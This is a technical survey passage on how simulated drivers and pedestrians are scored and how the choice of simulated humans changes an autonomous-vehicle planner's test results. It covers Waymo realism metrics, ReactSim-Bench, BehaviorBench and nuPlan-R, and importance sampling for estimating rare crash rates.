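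| Speed | Share of simulated steps | Share of recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 m/s | 10% | 0% |
| 2–4 m/s | 20% | 0% |
| 4–6 m/s | 40% | 50% |
| 6–8 m/s | 30% | 50% |

The recorded speed has a probability of 0.4 in half the steps and 0.3 in the other half. The software averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the T steps and converts the result back:

$$m=\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t)\right)=\sqrt{0.4\times 0.3}\approx 0.35.$$

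If the real driver had driven at under 2 m/s for the second half of the run, which is unlikely under the model, the result would be √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.20.

A model that copied the recording exactly in all 32 rollouts would put half its steps in each of the two upper bins and score only 0.5, because the metric pools all the time steps in one histogram. Montali and colleagues pooled them so that a simulated driver who brakes a second earlier than the real one isn't penalised for the timing. For yes-or-no features such as collisions, an exact copy scores 1.

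The total score is a weighted average over features and scenes. In 2023, collisions and leaving the road each had twice the weight of any other feature. Lu and colleagues list 2025 results with subtotals for the three groups of features, which are consistent with weights of 20% for motion, 45% for interaction and 35% for the map.

Varied futures score higher under this system. Montali and colleagues took a standard motion-prediction model and submitted 32 copies of its most probable future, which scored 0.338. Submitting 32 varied futures from the same model raised the score to 0.421.

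### What the scores look like

On the 2025 test, traffic in which everyone keeps the same speed and direction scores 0.3985. The simulated drivers of Lu and colleagues, whose style a tester can adjust, score 0.7145, helped by a step that selects from 128 candidates. The highest score in their comparison is 0.7855, for the version of SMART that Pei and colleagues fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, and the runner-up is 0.0003 behind. An exact copy of the recordings scores 0.8330, but Lu and colleagues take this figure from a 2024 paper, so it may have been calculated with an earlier version of the metric. Waymo's *Challenges* page says that the company is not holding a formal contest in 2026 but has kept the leaderboards open, so a newer entry may have passed 0.7855.

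Scores from different versions of the metric are not comparable. In the 2023 paper, constant-velocity traffic scores 0.287 and an exact copy of the recordings scores 0.722. A score of 0.72 would have been as good as that copy on the 2023 version, but it is well short of the leaders on the 2025 version. Even within a version, separate groups can get different results for nominally the same model. SMART with closed-loop fine-tuning scores 0.755 in the self-play study by Cornelisse and colleagues and 0.765 in the work of Wang and colleagues on correcting traffic models. The difference is about thirty times the gap between the top two entries in the 2025 comparison.

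Realism scores are safer to compare within one study than across studies. In the study by Cornelisse and colleagues, pure self-play scored 0.680, losing the most points on motion and interaction. Adding half an hour of human driving data raised the score to 0.725, and more data didn't raise it further. The imitation model scored highest, at 0.755. But when each model drove one car among replayed traffic, the imitation model collided most often, in 4.4% of runs, compared with 2.7% for pure self-play and 2.0% for self-play with human data. Replayed cars caused many of these collisions. When only at-fault collisions are counted, the imitation model did better than pure self-play but worse than self-play with human data. A model can therefore score high on realism and still drive poorly, though the evidence for this is weaker than the raw collision rates suggest.

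Wang and colleagues found a sharper conflict between the two. Their filter, which steers a traffic model away from movements that look unreasonable, cut the share of scenes with a collision from 15.7% to 10.8%. The share in recorded traffic is 5.2%, which is surprisingly high and probably reflects imprecise outlines around the tracked cars as well as real contacts. The filter therefore brought the collision rate closer to that of the recordings, but the realism score fell from 0.765 to 0.719. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to a flaw in the score, which is higher when a model reproduces even the unexplained stops in the recordings.

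The paper's figures suggest another cause of the lower score. With the filter, the average displacement error fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.55 m, but the smallest error among the 32 rollouts rose from 1.99 to 3.34 m. When the best rollout is hardly better than the average one, the rollouts must be very similar. The filter seems to have removed much of the variety along with the collisions. If so, part of the lower score is deserved, because real drivers vary.

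Removing collisions can also bias a safety test. Several entrants in the 2023 contest searched for rollouts without collisions or discarded those that had them. Montali and colleagues point out that if the autonomous vehicle caused the collision, discarding the rollout makes the vehicle look safer than it is.

### When the vehicle departs from the recording

The Waymo score has a serious gap when used for testing a new driving policy. It compares simulated traffic with a recording in which the autonomous vehicle drove in one particular way. The entrant's model also controls that vehicle in the simulation, so it can coordinate both sides of every encounter. Waymo's rules require the vehicle's part of the model to be separate from the rest so that new driving software could later replace it, but the contest never makes the replacement. Montali and colleagues suggest testing entries with vehicle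 policies that the entrants don't control.

The Waymo score checks the human model h in situations close to those the recorded vehicle met, but a test of a policy π depends on how h behaves in the situations that π creates.

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests traffic agents in situations of the second kind. In one scene, the autonomous vehicle leaves a ramp earlier than it did in the recording, and the car behind has to make room. One simulator kept that car near its recorded path and another slowed it down too little, and in both cases it hit the merging vehicle. A third simulator braked the car in time.

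To build the test, Zhang and colleagues picked nuPlan scenes with other cars close by and had a driving planner produce 16 alternative paths for the autonomous vehicle in each. They removed the planner's route instructions and increased its randomness to make new behavior more likely. Software then discarded paths that stayed too close to the recording, left the road, exceeded a car's physical limits, involved too little interaction, or ran into stationary or slow cars. People checked the remaining paths by hand, which left 2,636 scenarios. The vehicle changes its timing in 937 of these, its lateral position (for instance, by changing lanes) in 900, and its direction in 799.

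The vehicle follows its new path whatever happens, and the simulator controls everyone else. If the other cars replay their recorded movements, at least one collides with the vehicle in 83% of the scenarios, so most scenarios require the other cars to react.

The main measure is the number of cars at fault in a collision with the autonomous vehicle. A car isn't at fault if it has stopped or if the autonomous vehicle hits it from behind. The table gives this number per 100 scenarios, first when the simulator also drives the autonomous vehicle, as in the Waymo contest, and then when the vehicle takes its new path. MTR is a motion-prediction model, CTG and VBD use diffusion, and the last three choose movements from a vocabulary, as SMART does.

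| Traffic agents | Average displacement error | Collisions, simulator drives the vehicle | Collisions, vehicle takes new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | – | – | 98.3 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 7.8 | 14.6 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 25.3 | 62.0 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 8.2 | 22.8 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 1.3 | 14.2 |
| CAT-K | 0.80 m | 1.0 | 14.3 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 1.0 | 14.1 |

All the learned models react to some extent. But for the three that had almost no collisions when they controlled every agent, the number of collisions rises more than tenfold. Some of this increase comes from the paths, which Zhang and colleagues chose to cause conflicts, so even good drivers would collide more often on them.

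Zhang and colleagues conclude from two pairs of models that better realism does not necessarily bring better reactions. MTR is further from the recordings than CTG but has less than a quarter as many collisions, about 1,250 fewer over the whole test. The second pair is much weaker evidence. CAT-K is slightly more realistic than SMART and reacts slightly worse, but by only about two collisions in 2,636 scenarios. Of all six models, the three closest to the recordings also have the fewest collisions, so realism is still somewhat informative about reactions. The comparison measures realism only by displacement error and the likelihood of the motion features. It does not include the full Waymo score, nearly half of which comes from interaction.

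One finding shows a direct conflict between the two goals over how often a traffic model should replan. A model can plan several steps at once and carry them out before it uses new information about the scene. Replanning less often can raise the score in the Waymo contest, because each new prediction builds on the model's earlier errors. The motion-prediction model that Montali and colleagues submitted scored 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second and 0.575 when it replanned twice a second. In ReactSim-Bench, replanning more often generally reduced collisions, because the model responded sooner to what the vehicle was doing. A developer who tunes the replanning rate for the realism score may end up with simulated drivers that react too late to a cut-in.

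ReactSim-Bench judges reactions by safety, traffic rules and physical possibility, because nobody recorded how people would have responded to the altered paths. Drivers with perfect reflexes would score best, although real drivers are sometimes slow to react, and the rate at which they would have hit the vehicle in these 2,636 scenarios is unknown. The check on physical possibility is still useful. SMART exceeded an acceleration of 6 m/s² in almost 10% of its steps, compared with 0.16% for recorded cars, so some of its successful reactions may have been impossible for a real car.

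### Measuring pedestrians

The Waymo contest also scores pedestrians, but only near roads. The main collision count in ReactSim-Bench covers only vehicles. Testers combine several weaker measures for people around mobile robots.

Displacement error is even less informative here than in driving, because people mostly walk in straight lines and a robot changes their paths only a little. It can give a better score to a simulated pedestrian who hits the robot than to one who avoids it. For example, a recorded person might walk at 1.3 m/s for five seconds and step half a metre to the side for one of those seconds to let a robot pass. A simulated pedestrian who walks straight through the robot has an average error of 0.10 m. One who steps aside perfectly but walks 5% too fast drifts steadily away from the recorded position and has an average error of about 0.16 m.

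A tester can also compare distributions, such as those of walking speeds or the distances people keep from each other. This avoids penalizing a simulated person for being slightly ahead of or behind the real one, but a comparison over a whole dataset can hide large errors. Suppose real people slow down near the robot, while simulated people slow down by the same amount near the walls. If both happen equally often, the two speed distributions are identical. Montali and colleagues found that such whole-dataset comparisons were not very sensitive in their traffic experiments. For testing a robot, it makes more sense to compare speeds separately for each range of distances from the robot, and separately for people who meet it head-on and people who cross its path. Each split leaves fewer recordings per group, so the tester needs more recordings that include a robot.

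Comparisons with motion capture, like the one for *NavIsaacLab*, cover only the movement of the body.

Observers can notice flaws that the statistics don't capture, such as a pedestrian who hesitates for no reason. In a simple test, viewers see a recorded and a simulated clip side by side and say which is real. Both clips should use the same plain figures, or viewers may judge the graphics instead of the movement. If they pick the real clip in 60 of 100 independent pairs, they can probably tell the difference, because guessing would produce a score at least that high less than 3% of the time. A result of 55 would be inconclusive, because it is consistent with both guessing and a true rate of over 60%.

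Such ratings are only as reliable as the viewers' idea of normal behaviour. Most people have often watched others walk through a crowd, but few have seen many people meet a delivery robot, so their ratings of that encounter are closer to guesses. GPT-5's ratings of GROVE's screenshots are even weaker evidence.

### People who have met a real robot

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that compare how people walk with and without a robot. In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2017) had people cross the path of a robot that did not react to them. When two people cross paths, the one who would arrive first normally goes first, and both adjust a little. But people mostly let the robot pass, even when they would have been first. In a follow-up study a year later, the researchers programmed the robot to avoid people the way people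 avoid each other, and the walkers then treated it much as they would another person.

Researchers commonly add a robot to a social force simulation as one more pedestrian. Based on these results, that practice looks reasonable for the second robot and wrong for the first, although the two differed mainly in how they moved.

Much of the human data behind the simulators described so far, including ETH, UCY and the HandoverSim recordings, contains no robot. Some datasets include people near real robots, but they are small. JRDB has about an hour of recordings from a robot on a university campus. SCAND has almost nine hours, in which people steered two robots by remote control, but it was collected to teach robots to drive considerately rather than to document how pedestrians responded. THÖR has about an hour of precise motion capture in a laboratory, with a moving robot in only part of it.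 These three datasets total roughly eleven hours, whereas Waymo's motion dataset draws on about 570 hours (103,354 segments of 20 seconds).

More hours of the same kind of recording would not solve a deeper, circular problem. To trust a simulated test of a new robot, a developer wants to know that the simulated people react to it as real people would. But any existing recording shows reactions to an earlier robot, whose size, speed and behavior may differ. Recordings of people with the new robot can be made only after it has been near people, and the simulated test was supposed to happen before then.

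Old recordings are still useful if the old robot sometimes did what the new one does. If the old robot always stopped two metres away from people, the recordings don't show how people react to a robot that stops one metre away, and a simulator trained on them has to extrapolate. A developer can reduce this problem by having the recording robot vary its speed and stopping distance at random, within safe limits, so that the recordings are more likely to cover what later policies do. This helps with differences in movement, but not with a new robot shape, a new way of signalling, or the effects of familiarity. For example, one *AToM* participant gave way only in the later rounds, and a dataset of first meetings would have recorded that person as never giving way.

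## How the choice of simulated human changes a policy's score

Testers can measure how much a score depends on the simulated humans by changing them while keeping the policy, the scenarios and the scoring rules fixed. Several groups have done this for driving since 2025. Changing the simulated traffic can lower a policy's score by a third, though it often doesn't change how the policies rank.

### Five planners in eight kinds of traffic

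*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) presents BehaviorBench, which tests planners, the part of the driving software that decides where the car goes next. The simplest of its five planners applies the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to the test car itself. The second, PDM, won the nuPlan contest in 2023. It generates 15 candidate plans along its lane, assumes that everyone else will keep their current velocity, and carries out the best one. It cannot change lanes. The third planner learned by self-play with a simple reward, and the fourth is SMART, the network that imitates recorded drivers. The fifth is a hybrid that uses PDM until all 15 plans are unacceptable and then switches to the self-play planner.

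The eight kinds of traffic come from similar methods. Four are IDM, self-play, SMART and log replay. The other four come from a single self-play network that takes reward weights as an input. Distelzweig and colleagues set these weights to make the traffic drive aggressively, normally, cautiously or in a mixture of the three styles.

Each planner drove 1,000 random scenarios from the Waymo data and 1,000 interactive ones, chosen mainly for crossing paths, close encounters and dense traffic. A run scores zero if the planner causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise the score is

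$$0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}}+0.5\,S_{\text{lane alignment}}+0.3\,S_{\text{lane centring}}.$$

The table gives average scores out of 100 on the interactive set, leaving out the normal and mixed styles.

| Planner | IDM traffic | Self-play traffic | SMART traffic | Log replay | Aggressive traffic | Cautious traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15.1 | 20.5 | 15.7 | 12.1 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| PDM | 24.0 | 29.1 | 30.4 | 20.6 | 34.0 | 16.5 |
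| Self-play | 46.7 | 59.5 | 48.5 | 38.8 | 58.4 | 44.3 |
| SMART | 27.7 | 33.3 | 36.2 | 37.7 | 34.9 | 21.5 |
| Hybrid | 48.5 | 59.4 | 54.1 | 41.7 | 64.0 | 47.6 |

The self-play planner loses about a fifth of its score when it is tested in IDM traffic instead of traffic like itself, and about a third when it is tested in log replay. The ranking of the planners hardly changes. The hybrid comes first in seven of the eight kinds of traffic, and in the eighth it trails the self-play planner by less than 0.2 points. SMART, PDM and IDM follow in that order in all eight.

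The gaps between planners change much more. The self-play planner leads SMART by 26 points in self-play traffic, 19 in IDM traffic, 12 in SMART traffic and about 1 in log replay. With 1,000 scenarios, a one-point lead could easily be due to chance. A developer would therefore reach much the same conclusion from most of these tests about which planner is better, but not about whether the better one is worth its extra cost.

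On the random set, the hybrid policy ranks first in all eight kinds of traffic, followed by PDM, self-play, IDM and SMART. Replacing the interactive scenarios with random ones moves PDM from fourth place to second and SMART from third to last, which alters the ranking more than any change of traffic does.

Aggressive traffic is easier than cautious traffic for every planner, so adding aggressive drivers may not make a test harder. Cautious drivers tend to block the way. The simulator also removes cars that have reached their goals, so fast, aggressive drivers probably leave the road emptier. The self-play planner has a further advantage because it trained on a reward similar to the aggressive drivers' reward, which has a small penalty for collisions and none for discomfort.

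### Cars that cannot brake

The outcomes of the self-play planner's runs on the interactive set show where the points went.

| Outcome | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | Log replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 96.9% | 80.2% | 63.7% |
| At-fault collision | 0.5% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Left the road | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Other | 2.4% | 15.4% | 14.3% |

"Other" covers runs in which the planner ran out of time or another car was at fault in a collision. Most of the drop between the first two columns comes from these runs. The whole drop between IDM traffic and log replay comes from the increase in at-fault collisions.

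It is unfair to blame the planner for some of those collisions. Distelzweig and colleagues don't blame it if it is standing still, or if a car hits it from behind while it keeps its lane. But suppose the planner pulls out at a junction a second earlier than the recorded driver did, and a recorded car on the main road continues at its recorded speed. If that car is in front of the test car when they collide and the gap was closing, the planner is at fault under the rules, although a real driver might well have braked.

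When used as a planner, SMART has fewer at-fault collisions in log replay (8.7%) than in IDM traffic (14.3%). It learned to drive like the recorded humans, so it tends to drive where the recorded traffic left room for a car. PDM's rate rises only from 1.7% in IDM traffic to 3.1% in log replay, but PDM reaches its goal in 21% of the replayed scenarios and seldom gets far enough to enter another road user's path.

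The self-play planner's at-fault rate is at most 5.9% in the seven kinds of traffic that can react. Roughly 15 of the 21 percentage points under log replay therefore seem to depend on the other cars' inability to respond. Some of those 15 points may still reflect a real fault, because log replay also exposes a planner that forces its way into a junction and relies on others to brake. BehaviorBench's figures do not separate these cases from the unavoidable ones.

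To check whether a collision happened only because the recorded car could not brake, a tester could rerun it with a car that can, for instance at 4 m/s² after a one-second delay. At 12 m/s, that car would travel 12 m before braking and another 18 m before stopping. If the planner had pulled out 40 m ahead of it, the collision would disappear. If the planner had pulled out 20 m ahead, the car would still be moving fast when it reached that point, and the planner would deserve much of the blame.

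BehaviorBench varies its drivers widely across eight kinds of traffic, but in all eight its pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded movements and never react. The planner is always at fault for touching a pedestrian or cyclist, even if the cyclist rides into the side of its car.

### Learned drivers in nuPlan

*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov et al., 2025) replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with cars controlled by SMART and tested 14 planners. According to the summary in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter et al., 2026), tests with IDM traffic had overestimated how well the planners drove. With SMART, scores fell by different amounts for different planners, and the ranking changed.

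*nuPlan-R* instead uses a diffusion model to control the other cars, and tests eight planners and a controller that retraces the recorded human drive. These are the scores on its harder set of scenarios.

| Planner | Method | IDM traffic | Learned traffic | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | Replay | 68.8 | 85.9 | – |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules and learning | 76.1 | 67.4 | 1st → 3rd |
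| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.2 | 67.3 | 2nd → 4th |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learned | 68.8 | 75.7 | 3rd → 1st |
| IDM | Rules | 62.3 | 57.5 | 4th → 5th |
| PlanTF | Learned | 60.3 | 73.4 | 5th → 2nd |
| RasterModel | Learned | 52.4 | 51.1 | 6th → 7th |
| UrbanDriver | Learned | 49.1 | 55.7 | 7th → 6th |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 42.8 | 46.1 | 8th → 8th |

PDM-Closed has the same design as the PDM planner in BehaviorBench. On the random set, the planners that rely on rules lost no more than two points, four of the five learned planners gained between three and six points, and the ranking did not change.

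Distelzweig and colleagues say the hard set consists of scenarios in which PDM-Closed did especially badly. This selection puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage against the other planners, but it is unlikely to have caused the eight-point fall. If scenarios are chosen because a planner did badly in them with one kind of traffic, its score should, if anything, rise a little with another.

*nuPlan-R* suggests that rule-based planners had benefited from the simplicity of IDM cars. It also shows IDM cars behaving worse than people. At one junction, an IDM car keeps strictly to its lane centre and turns into the test car's path, while a car driven by a learned model adjusts its turn to avoid a conflict. A planner that drives like a person may lose points when tested among IDM cars.

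The first row of the table suggests another influence, because the recorded drive gains 17 points even though it cannot react to anything. The gain must come from the other cars, which may make room for it or stay closer to what the recorded traffic did. In *nuPlan-R*, only the cars that interact most with the test car react, and the rest replay their recordings. Traffic closer to the recordings would also suit planners trained to imitate recorded drivers. The evidence for this is mixed, since replay alone does not lower PDM-Closed's score. *CaRL* reports that PDM-Closed scores over 92 on nuPlan's ordinary scenarios in both replayed and IDM traffic.

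The ranking also depends on how testers define success. If a planner succeeds in a hard scenario by avoiding any severe failure, PDM-Closed (80.9%) is slightly ahead of PlanTF (79.4%) even in learned traffic. If success instead requires a score above 0.5 on every core component, PlanTF leads by 67.3% to 46.7%.

Hagedorn and colleagues' results suggest that IDM traffic inflates planners' scores, but most learned planners in *nuPlan-R* score higher without it. In BehaviorBench, replacing IDM traffic with SMART raised the scores of all five planners by 0.7 to 8.5 points on the interactive set and lowered them by 1.4 to 2.8 points on the random set. Whether IDM traffic makes a test too easy may therefore depend on the scenarios, which could explain the disagreement.

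### Scores that reward following the recording

Hajieghrary and colleagues propose that the scoring method causes part of the shift. Some benchmarks give points for staying near the recorded human path. As traffic becomes more reactive, the test car has more reason to leave that path, so its score on these benchmarks can fall even if it drives just as well.

The test car breaks one of their 25 rules whenever it is more than 2.4 m from where the recorded car was at that moment. A planner that follows the human's route perfectly at 10 m/s, but 0.3 seconds late, is 3 m away and breaks the rule the whole time. The recorded drive always scores 100% on this rule, however badly the human drove.

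In 150 Waymo scenarios, the planner scored 10.1 percentage points lower than the recorded human drive on the two rules tied to the recording. On 16 rules about safety and traffic law, the average difference was 0.04 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 points worse to 0.52 better. Counting all 25 rules, the planner did worse than the human in 44 scenarios and better in 32, but counting only those 16, it did worse in 30 and better in 34.

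Two further checks support this. When Hajieghrary and colleagues pulled the car towards the recorded path at every step, the penalty almost disappeared while the safety scores barely changed. Two other planners, which did not try to follow the recording, also lost far more on the two rules (67 and 32 points) than on the 16 (about 2 points each). However, the averages hide some real faults. Hajieghrary and colleagues' own planner did two to three points worse at keeping to drivable surfaces and observing the speed limit, mostly in scenarios where it strayed far from the human's path.

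The experiment shows that rules tied to the recorded path can distort a score, but it does not explain the results in nuPlan. All of its traffic was IDM, so it did not measure the effect of changing the traffic. Hajieghrary and colleagues also found no such rule in nuPlan's closed-loop score, which *nuPlan-R* reports. The proposed bias would in any case have lowered scores in learned traffic, but most learned planners scored higher there. BehaviorBench's score has no term for distance from the recorded path either. Hajieghrary and colleagues claim to explain only part of the shifts, and their explanation seems to account for almost none of the shift in these two benchmarks.

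Replayed traffic can still favour planners that imitate recorded driving, as SMART's improvement in log replay suggests. A tester could measure both effects by running the same planners in several kinds of traffic and separately reporting the results for any rules tied to the recording.

### Training and testing with the same drivers

A policy that does well in training may owe part of its score to errors in the human model, and a short calculation shows how large that part can be. Write J\*(π) for a policy's real score and ε₁(π) for the error that human model 1 introduces, so that the simulated score is

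$$J_1(\pi)=J^*(\pi)+\varepsilon_1(\pi).$$

Suppose ten policies all have a true score of 80, and the errors in their simulated scores are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3. The highest simulated score will average 84.6. With 1,000 policies, it will average 89.7, even though the human model is right on average.

Testing the winner against a second human model removes the inflation if the two models' errors are unrelated. If the errors have the same spread and a correlation ρ, and are jointly normal, then

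$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_2(\hat\pi)]=\rho\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_1(\hat\pi)],$$

where π̂ is the chosen policy. With ρ = 0.6, the best of ten would still score 82.8 with the second model, 2.8 points too high.

This fits the self-play planner's results. It caused a collision in 0.5% of the interactive scenarios in traffic like its own and in 4.0% in IDM traffic, so a developer who tested it only with its training partners would have seen an eighth as many collisions. More training did not steadily reduce the collision rate in IDM traffic. When Distelzweig and colleagues tested versions of the planner throughout a training run of 100 billion steps, that rate stayed about ten times as high as the rate in the planner's own traffic, which was near zero at every check. A more detailed reward widened the gap.

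It is worth keeping some human models out of training, because testing a policy with them exposes habits that work with only one kind of partner. Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked study used a held-out model as its proxy cook, and Habitat 3.0 also tests robots with partners they have not trained with. A model stops being held out once developers use its results to choose between versions of a policy, because their choices, like training, then favour versions that exploit the model's errors.

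A long list of test models can also contain less variety than its length suggests. Five of BehaviorBench's eight kinds of traffic come from self-play, and four of those share one network. The self-play planner leads SMART by 18.5 points on average across all eight kinds. The lead falls to 13.9 points if the five self-play kinds count as one, alongside IDM, SMART and log replay.

Developers can also vary the drivers during training. Distelzweig and colleagues credit GIGAFLOW, which trained with a wide range of reward weights, with narrowing the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic. Its training took ten days and 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Varying the drivers should make a policy less dependent on any one kind, but a tester still has to decide how much each kind should count. The self-play planner scores from 39 to 60 on the same 1,000 scenarios, depending on the simulated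 drivers, and choosing a figure within that range requires data on how often real drivers give way, hesitate or fail to brake.

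## How rare dangerous situations are found and counted

A thousand scenarios are enough to distinguish a planner that causes collisions in 4% of runs from one that causes them in 0.5%. They provide almost no information about a failure that happens once in a million runs, yet a fleet with a million encounters a day would have that failure about once a day.

Engineers need examples of rare failures to fix their causes, while people deciding whether to deploy the robot need to know how often failures happen. These aims call for different methods, because anything that makes a simulator produce more failures also distorts the estimated failure rate unless the tester corrects for it.

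### What a clean record proves

If a policy fails in a fraction p of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% at

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

A tester who has seen no failures in n runs can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean doorway meetings the limit is 1%, and after a million it is three in a million. (The approximation is rough for small n. Ten clean trials give an exact limit of 26%, not 30%.)

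*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles. Autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, had driven 1.3 million miles at the time. It had driven nearly 200 million by early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, but presumably with many versions of the software, and the formula assumes a vehicle that doesn't change. More common events require far fewer miles. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough.

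A test record with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. To estimate the rate itself, the tester must observe failures, and the relative standard error of the estimate is about one divided by the square root of their number. Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100 million runs if the policy fails once in a million. Kalra and Paddock define precision more strictly, as half the width of a 95% confidence interval, which would raise the figure to 384 million runs. By that definition, measuring the road fatality rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

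Simulation costs less than driving real miles, but 100 million runs of 75 seconds each add up to 238 years. A thousand computers, each running one simulation in real time, would need about 12 weeks, and the developer would have to repeat the runs after every change to the policy.

### Making the rare event common

Importance sampling cuts the number of runs by making the dangerous event happen more often and giving each resulting failure less weight. If P(x) is the natural probability of a run x, and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulation, the estimated failure rate is

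$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,w_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where I is 1 for a run that ends in failure and 0 for any other.

Suppose a pedestrian beside the road steps out in front of the car with probability 0.0001, and the car hits 1% of the people who do this, so collisions happen once in a million runs. The tester makes the pedestrian step out in half the runs and gives each collision a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 to correct for this. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 pedestrians step out and the car hits about 100 of them. The estimated collision rate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million. Because the estimate comes from 100 collisions, it has the same 10% error as 100 million runs with the original probability.

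The estimate assumes that people step out with probability 0.0001. If they step out three times as often, the estimate is three times too low, and more runs only narrow the uncertainty around the wrong value. Once the true frequency is known, the tester can easily correct the estimate by recomputing the weights, without new runs. But measuring that frequency to within 10% requires watching about a million real pedestrians instead of simulating them. An error in the 1% is harder to fix. That figure depends on whether people who have stepped out freeze, run on or jump back, so the tester needs a better simulated pedestrian and new runs.

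The tester may also have amplified the wrong event. Suppose that once in a million runs in which nobody steps out, the car hits someone who was already standing in the road, hidden by a parked van. The true collision rate is then about two in a million. Only 10,000 of the test runs have nobody stepping out, so there is a 99% chance that this collision never appears, and the tester reports one in a million with an error of 10%. In the remaining 1% of tests, a single such collision carries a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. The estimate is "unbiased", which only means that it averages out to the right answer over many repetitions of the test, and nearly every individual test reports about half the true rate.

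The weights become more unequal in longer runs, because each run's weight is a product with one factor for every decision a simulated human makes. For example, a simulated driver might make 100 decisions, each with a 1% chance of being dangerous in reality and a 10% chance in the test. A test run with no dangerous decisions has a weight of about 13,800, while a typical run, with ten, has a weight of about 0.0000005. A few runs can therefore determine the estimate, so it helps to interfere with the simulated humans as seldom as possible.

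### Learning when to interfere

In the pedestrian example, the tester knew which event to make common, but in dense traffic it is much less obvious which of the surrounding cars should do something dangerous, and at which tenth of a second. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). The surrounding cars follow probabilities estimated from recorded driving, except when the network intervenes.

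1. At each time step, the software makes a deliberately high estimate of the chance that the vehicle under test will crash within, say, the next second.
2. If that chance is negligible, everyone drives naturally. The software deletes the step from the training data and joins up the steps on either side.
3. If the situation is critical, the simulator may have a selected car make a dangerous move. The network learns how probable each such move should be.
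4. At the end of the run, the software multiplies the probability ratios to get the run's weight. A crash earns a negative reward that grows with the weight, and a run without a crash earns zero.
5. The learning algorithm adjusts the network, using only the critical steps.

The reward for a crash is −W_π W_b, where W_π is the run's weight under the network being trained and W_b is its weight under the fixed probabilities used to generate the training runs. The average reward over those runs is exactly minus the part of the estimate's variance that the tester can influence, so a network with a higher average reward makes the test more efficient.

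Deleting the uncritical steps makes the learning "dense". Feng and colleagues tried it on the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible, where it removed 99.3% of the steps. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the steps did not.

The table compares the number of runs needed until a 90% confidence interval reached no more than 30% to either side of the estimate.

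| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the vehicle crashed about once in 6.3 million runs in natural traffic and once in 312 runs in trained traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. The comparison is less exact than one might expect from 234 million natural runs, because at the natural-traffic rate they contain only about 37 crashes, and far fewer of any particular type.

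The reported speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times covers two different kinds of result. The larger figures come from the test tracks, where a real Lincoln drove on an otherwise empty road while its software received simulated cars as if they were there. The figure of 25 million tests in natural traffic must be a calculation, because nobody could have driven the car through that many. If some kind of crash was too rare to appear in the 156 runs, it is missing from both the estimate and the confidence interval.

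Feng and colleagues ran into a related problem when they let the network generate its own training runs instead of using a fixed method to generate them. Crashes in training became more frequent, but the estimated crash rate came out too low.

Testing a second vehicle model in the same trained traffic, without any adjustment, was again about 1,000 times faster than testing it in natural traffic. This helps developers of learned policies, who retrain often. But "unbiased" here means that the results agree on average with those in Feng and colleagues' own natural traffic. They argue that this traffic represents the real world because it comes entirely from recorded driving. That is a strong assumption, because traffic agents that match recordings often collide with a vehicle that does something new. If the simulated drivers give way too readily, the fast test reproduces that error.

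### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. This is useful to an engineer who wants to repair a policy, since they don't need a failure rate and may not know which events to make more likely in simulation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrates the method on a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

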